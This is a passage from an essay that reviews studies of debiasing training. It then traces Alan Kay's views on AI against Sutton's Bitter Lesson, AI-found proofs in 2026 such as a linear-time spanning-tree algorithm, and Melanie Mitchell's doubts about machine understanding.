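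The game tempted players into three errors while they searched for a missing neighbor. One was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already believe. After each level, players learned how biased their choices had been and practiced on new problems. The second experiment covered three other biases, with a follow-up after twelve weeks. Average bias scores fell as follows:

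| Training | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% |
| First video | 19% | 20% |
| Second game | 32% | 24% |
| Second video | 26% | 19% |

The game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, but they also improved on three it had not covered. The videos were better at teaching people to recognize and name the biases, but the games generally did more to reduce them. This supports Kay's emphasis on training over information.

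Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from having taken the test before. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another study in which people who watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though they improved less than people who played a game.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge ran a harder test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They had graduate business students in Paris play the first game either before or after a class exercise that nobody connected with the game. The exercise retold the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning as a decision about a car race. Engine failure was almost certain at that day's temperature, but students could see this only by comparing a graph of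 races with failures to a graph of races without them.

Most students in both groups made the wrong choice, which was to race: 72% of the 108 untrained students and 59% of the 182 trained ones. Sellier and colleagues call this a 29% reduction, but the percentages work out to about 19%. Among students who had trained six or seven weeks earlier, 63% chose to race, which was not significantly worse than the 57% among those who had trained within the past 11 days. The students had picked their own training dates, so the groups may have differed from the start, but this is less likely because the effect was at least as large among students who trained within three days before or after the exercise.

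This was the only study Korteling and colleagues found in their review of the field that properly tested whether training carried over to a realistic and unfamiliar task. They suspect that the students had learned the trick of looking for evidence against a hypothesis and had not become less biased in general. Like Kay, they trace biases to evolution and the structure of the brain, which they think may be why training has so little effect. But a shortage of studies doesn't show that training fails, and a trick that works on an unfamiliar problem weeks later is useful.

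Larger reviews suggest modest gains. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. It is uncertain how far such gains carry over outside the classroom.

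Longer training may do better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 113 students in a semester-long course and 284 in other philosophy classes. Students in the course learned simple rules, such as ignoring money or effort you can't get back, and practiced spotting where each rule applied. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 1 was the right answer, the trained students' average score on that rule went from 5.4 to 1.4, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. Sixteen months later, among those who replied, the averages were 1.9 for the trained students and 4.2 for the others, and the trained students were still ahead on three of the other four rules.

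Students had chosen their own courses, however, and only 28 of the 113 who were trained answered the last survey. Its questions were new, but their format was the same as before and may have reminded students of the class. A semester of practice is closer to what Kay wants from schools than an hour with a game, but nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to use a dangerous new power.

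## Computing power and understanding in Kay's remarks on AI, 1982 to 2026

Kay has commented on thinking machines for more than forty years, usually in passing and with more interest in the person using the machine than in the machine. His remarks suggest a contrast between computing power and understanding. Computing power is the amount of calculation a machine can do, whatever ideas direct it. Understanding is a grasp of why something is so, good enough to explain, check and extend it. This working definition isn't Kay's, and he doesn't draw the contrast in these terms, so a reader has to piece it together from interviews and essays sometimes decades apart.

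### The computer as a partner

Kay didn't explain his 1982 maxim that a computer shouldn't act as if it knows everything, but he probably meant it as advice to software designers. He says more in *Alan Kay interviewed* (1990), a conversation for the television series *The Machine that Changed the World*. He recalled that the first computers, because of their size, acquired a kind of priesthood in white coats. Some people expected, hoped or feared that the machines would take over the world, but "none of those things happened," he said.

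By Kay's account, many people in different places began to think of the computer as a "complementary partner" toward the end of the 1950s, a machine that would do well what people do badly. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, imagined an "advice-taker" that would search the world's stored knowledge for its user. Kay described this agent as perhaps not as smart as a person but expert at finding things, and said people would have to give it advice.

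Kay's best example of such a partnership is Sketchpad, a drawing program that Ivan Sutherland wrote at MIT in 1962. The user drew a rough shape and said which angles should be right angles, and the program straightened the drawing. It could also work out the stresses in a bridge, although Sutherland had not programmed it with any knowledge of bridges. The user drew the bridge and stated how its parts pushed and pulled, and the program looked for numbers that satisfied all the rules at once.

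Kay said in 1990 that nobody could buy a system that did everything Sketchpad had done, even though computers had since become vastly more powerful. Some engineering programs of the late 1980s did enforce geometric rules much as Sketchpad had, so whether he was right depends largely on how strictly one reads "everything". He also thought that Sutherland's awful display had helped. It drew each line as a series of flickering dots, which forced Sutherland to ask what a computer could offer that paper couldn't, whereas later designers used their good displays to imitate paper.

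### A teacher for every learner

In his 2008 statement on technology and peace, Kay returned to what he called a 50-year-old question, whether a computer could act "better than no teacher and better than a poor teacher". He chose this modest standard because good teachers are scarce everywhere, and a machine could do a great deal of good without matching the best of them. One of the hardest and most useful versions would teach children to read and write their own language without human help.

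He wrote that some of the best people in computing had already failed at this. The few exceptions were "brute force designs" that took a great deal of time and money to produce. By "brute force" he seems to mean the labor of building them, not raw calculation. He believed that the computers and techniques of 2008 were good enough for a serious effort to succeed, for less than the cost of a B-2 bomber. In the same statement he complained about devices that use "lots of transistors without advancing anything important".

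Nobody made the effort he proposed, so we can't know whether he was right about 2008. Large language models can now hold a conversation on almost any school subject, but they learn from enormous amounts of text and need far more computing power than anyone was using for education in 2008. They also don't necessarily teach well. Kay wondered whether the difficulties of math, science and engineering are "the real benefits when mastered". If they are, a model that does a child's homework takes the benefit away, while a good tutor would leave the hard part to the child. The same model can do either, depending on how people design and use it.

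### Intelligence as architecture

Kay made his most direct remarks on AI in an emailed interview with the Indian technology site FactorDaily. He was 76, so the remarks date from 2016 or early 2017. Asked what AI can and can't do, he distinguished the human brain from the human mind and said that people differ in depth of thinking for partly genetic and partly cultural reasons. He said that making a mind like a dog's or a cat's would be a great breakthrough, as would then making one that works like a human's, but that AI's funders mainly wanted "mind models" that would rank with superior human thinking.

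Kay thought some of this was possible without copying human minds. He argued that most superior thinking comes from inventions such as science and from the learning they require. He was applying to machines his old view of science as a remedy for poor thinking. If superior thinking comes mostly from methods, something quite unlike a person might also use them. But he said that people and machines won't be able to communicate and understand each other until researchers have worked out many important parts of the human mind, and that few people were interested in that science.

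Kay then compared intelligence with life. Philosophers once asked whether living things needed a nonphysical ingredient, and the answer seems to be that life is a special arrangement of simple elements. He expected intelligence, too, to be a matter of "architecture" and not of "something special". He was worried partly because this leaves many possibilities open. He compared work on the "meta-systems of thought" to tampering with those of life, and said that doing it "without enough thought" was likely to be quite dangerous, though he didn't say what might go wrong.

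When the interviewer asked how to tell real AI from marketing, Kay answered, "See above." Much of the rest of the interview is about people who adopt new tools but keep their old ideas. He said programmers adopted the word "objects" but mostly used objects to simulate older ways of organizing data. He told young engineers to try to understand their field the way physicists have to understand Newton. One Laptop Per Child, a project to give cheap computers to children in poor countries, had lacked the money and time for good lessons and for software that could teach without outside help, he said. He also thought startups were a bad place for research, since they have no time to look for the right problem and "research means you can change your mind".

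A note in the interview names Kay as an adviser to OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. OpenAI listed him among its advisers when it announced its founding in December 2015. The role doesn't show what he thinks of language models, because OpenAI released its first one in 2018. At the time, he was interested in other work. In a 2016 question session on the forum Hacker News, *Alan Kay has agreed to do an AMA today*, he said that his group in the 1970s had mostly been thinking of "human advancement", or what Engelbart's group called "Human Augmentation".

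Kay was right that machines could do some superior thinking without human-type minds. AI now proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and researchers did not have to build a dog's mind first. His reservation about communication has held up less well, since language models converse fluently even though the science he asked for is far from finished.

Kay returned to the subject on the Generalist podcast of 15 July 2025. The show notes list intelligence and wisdom, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's story about a military robot, and misunderstandings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Three days later, in the letter *I was asked, "What advice would you give a young creator?"* (2025), Kay wrote that society can't let industry simply scale up powerful technologies exponentially. He called the "Art of Wisdom"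 the most creative, most difficult and most important art. He was writing about technology in general, but exponential scaling fairly describes how laboratories have improved AI.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that scaling works better than human insight. AI researchers, he writes, keep making the mistake of building their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helps for a while but then holds the program back, and a more general method eventually overtakes it by using more computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

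Chess is one of Sutton's examples. Researchers had tried for years to program human understanding of the game into computers, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves. Sutton gives similar accounts of speech recognition and computer vision. He concludes that researchers should build machines that can make discoveries instead of programming in what people have already discovered.

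If a point of view means an expert's concepts, this weakens Kay's slogan, because the concepts would be worth 80 IQ points for a few years and then become a handicap.

One could reply that choosing a general method is itself a point of view. Someone had to see Go as a problem that a program could learn by playing itself, and extra computers would have been little use to a researcher who didn't. Sketchpad is another example. Its general solver had no built-in knowledge of bridges, as Sutton would recommend, but Sutherland had the idea of treating a drawing as a set of rules to satisfy. However, if every successful method counts as a point of view, no result could count against Kay's slogan. A testable claim is that a better idea sometimes achieves what no affordable amount of extra computing power could.

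In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted the common view that language models are the best confirmation of his essay. Language models use vast amounts of computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge because they learn by imitating what people have written. They don't learn from the consequences of their own actions. Sutton expected systems that do to overtake them, which would repeat the bitter lesson. On this view, the people whose points of view fill a language model's training text deserve part of the credit for what it achieves.

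### The cheapest network

A problem about networks makes it possible to compare ideas with computing power directly. Suppose a planner wants to connect several towns as cheaply as possible and knows what each possible road would cost. The cheapest set of roads that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. One method, which Joseph Kruskal published in 1956, is to go through the roads from cheapest to dearest and build each one unless its two ends are already connected:

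| Road | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | Build |
| B–C | 2 | Build |
| A–C | 3 | Skip, because B already connects A and C |
| C–D | 4 | Build |
| B–D | 5 | Skip, because C already connects B and D |

The total is 7. With four towns, the planner could compare every possible network, but with 20 towns and a possible road between each pair, there are 20¹⁸ networks, or about 260 billion trillion. A computer that checked a billion a second would need about 8 million years. Kruskal's rule requires only sorting the 190 roads and going down the list. No likely improvement in computers would make up for not knowing the rule.

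Computer scientists have since looked for the fastest possible method. The ideal is linear time, meaning that twice as many roads take about twice as long. No method can do better, because it has to look at every road at least once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they already had a linear-time method that makes random choices. The best method without randomness was slower than linear time by a factor that grows so slowly that it wouldn't exceed 4 for any network a computer could store. Removing that factor was a major open problem for decades, and Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

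Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved it in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted on 23 November 2026. In a passage Aaronson quotes, they write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They used OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, carefully verified the work, and then simplified and clarified it.

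This is a striking success for Sutton's side, because a general system found what specialists had missed. The new algorithm saves almost no computing time in practice, since the factor it removes was never more than 4. Its value is as an idea that helps people understand the problem, so computing power had produced something very like a better point of view. Kay's slogan doesn't rule this out, but all his examples are about people, and he had treated the computer as the partner that calculates while a person supplies the concepts.

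The result can't show how much computation alone contributed. Decades of human papers on spanning trees are publicly available, and the model very probably learned from many of them. People also chose to work on the problem and knew enough to check the answer.

### Proved and understood

Kruskal's rule is also a good example of the difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why. If no two roads cost the same and the towns are divided into any two groups, the cheapest road between the groups must belong to the cheapest network. Adding that road to a network that lacks it creates a loop, which must cross between the groups a second time by a more expensive road. Removing the more expensive road leaves the towns connected for less money. In the table, for example, D can be one group and the other three towns the other. If a network reaches D by the road from B, replacing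 that road with the one from C saves 1.

Someone who knows only that a computer has checked the rule can use it safely, but they need to follow this argument to explain the rule, check it on a new map or extend it, for instance by seeing that the most expensive road in any loop is never needed.

Mathematicians faced gaps like this before AI. In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for finding minimum spanning trees and proved that no method could be faster by more than a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast it was.

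AI has made such gaps much more common. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, and the next day Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many kinds of problem. The proof passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer confirm that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

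Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof of the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI, and she described its central construction as "some alien craziness". When she asked Astra what one component was supposed to achieve, it assembled an answer from claims scattered across the paper. Kay's worry about communication looks more justified here than in ordinary conversation, because the machine's reasoning was correct but an expert could barely follow it without a machine's help.

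The mathematics blogger and computer scientist Bill Gasarch, in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), notes that Lean checks whatever theorem someone writes into it. A person still has to understand the statement well enough to see that it is the one mathematicians meant. Gasarch expects people to produce readable and enlightening accounts of the proofs in time. AI may be able to help them, since his fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Anthropic's model Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one.

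Understanding also comes in degrees. On the day the spanning-tree paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture from the 1970s about the permanent, a relative of the determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. As tables get larger, the number of steps needed to calculate the permanent grows far faster than the number needed for the determinant. A day later, Aaronson could name the main techniques in the proofs. He thought there was probably also a story about how they get around an obstacle that limits some other methods, "but I don't know how to tell it yet".

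### Whether the machine understands

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a right answer is much evidence of how a machine reached it. In the podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), she distinguishes performance from competence. A student who has memorized a solution performs well but can't solve a slightly different problem.

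Mitchell's cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was reading people's faces for the cue to stop tapping. Mitchell describes a similar surprise with an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams. It could still answer them when researchers removed the diagrams, because the wording of the questions hinted at the answers.

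Her 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, gives more examples. One network classified skin lesions partly by whether the picture included a ruler, because doctors had more often photographed malignant lesions beside one. Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and all the models they tested did substantially worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The size of those five doesn't affect the total, which is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

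These tests used older systems, so they are poor evidence of what a model can do at the end of 2026. Mitchell's broader point, which doesn't depend on them, is that a person who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, while AI's abilities are "jagged", with surprising failures next to great successes. She also doubts that understanding is a single thing. She and her colleagues have found that a chatbot can write a coherent short story and then get questions about it wrong.

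Others think the matter is settled. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues, has the subtitle "The evidence is clear". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network can't predict text well without learning about the world the text describes. But as The Yale Review also reports, he said in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

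The new mathematics addresses part of Mitchell's doubt better than either argument does. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. Nobody knew the answer to the spanning-tree problem, so Astra can't have picked it up from a questioner's cues or memorized it from a textbook.

Speaking to Quanta in July, before the autumn's results, Mitchell called an AI solution to a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős creative because it joined two distant ideas. It also reminded her of a program Douglas Lenat wrote around the 1970s, which combined mathematical ideas by the hundred and left a person to find the few good ones. That comparison doesn't fit the Unique Games proof, which was complete and came with a computer check.

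If understanding means being able to explain, check and extend, today's best models understand a good deal of mathematics. They may understand other subjects less well. Mathematics is unusual because a program can test whether an answer is right, and Mitchell thinks most science is much more open-ended. A computer would be even less able to check answers to the political and environmental problems that worry Kay.

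Mitchell once asked a panel of famous scientists whether AI would add to human understanding of the world, and they replied, "Why should we care about that?" Kay would care, since he wanted computers to advance people. For that purpose, a correct proof that nobody can follow is unfinished, so Khanna, Putterman and Song did an essential part of the work when they simplified and clarified the algorithm.
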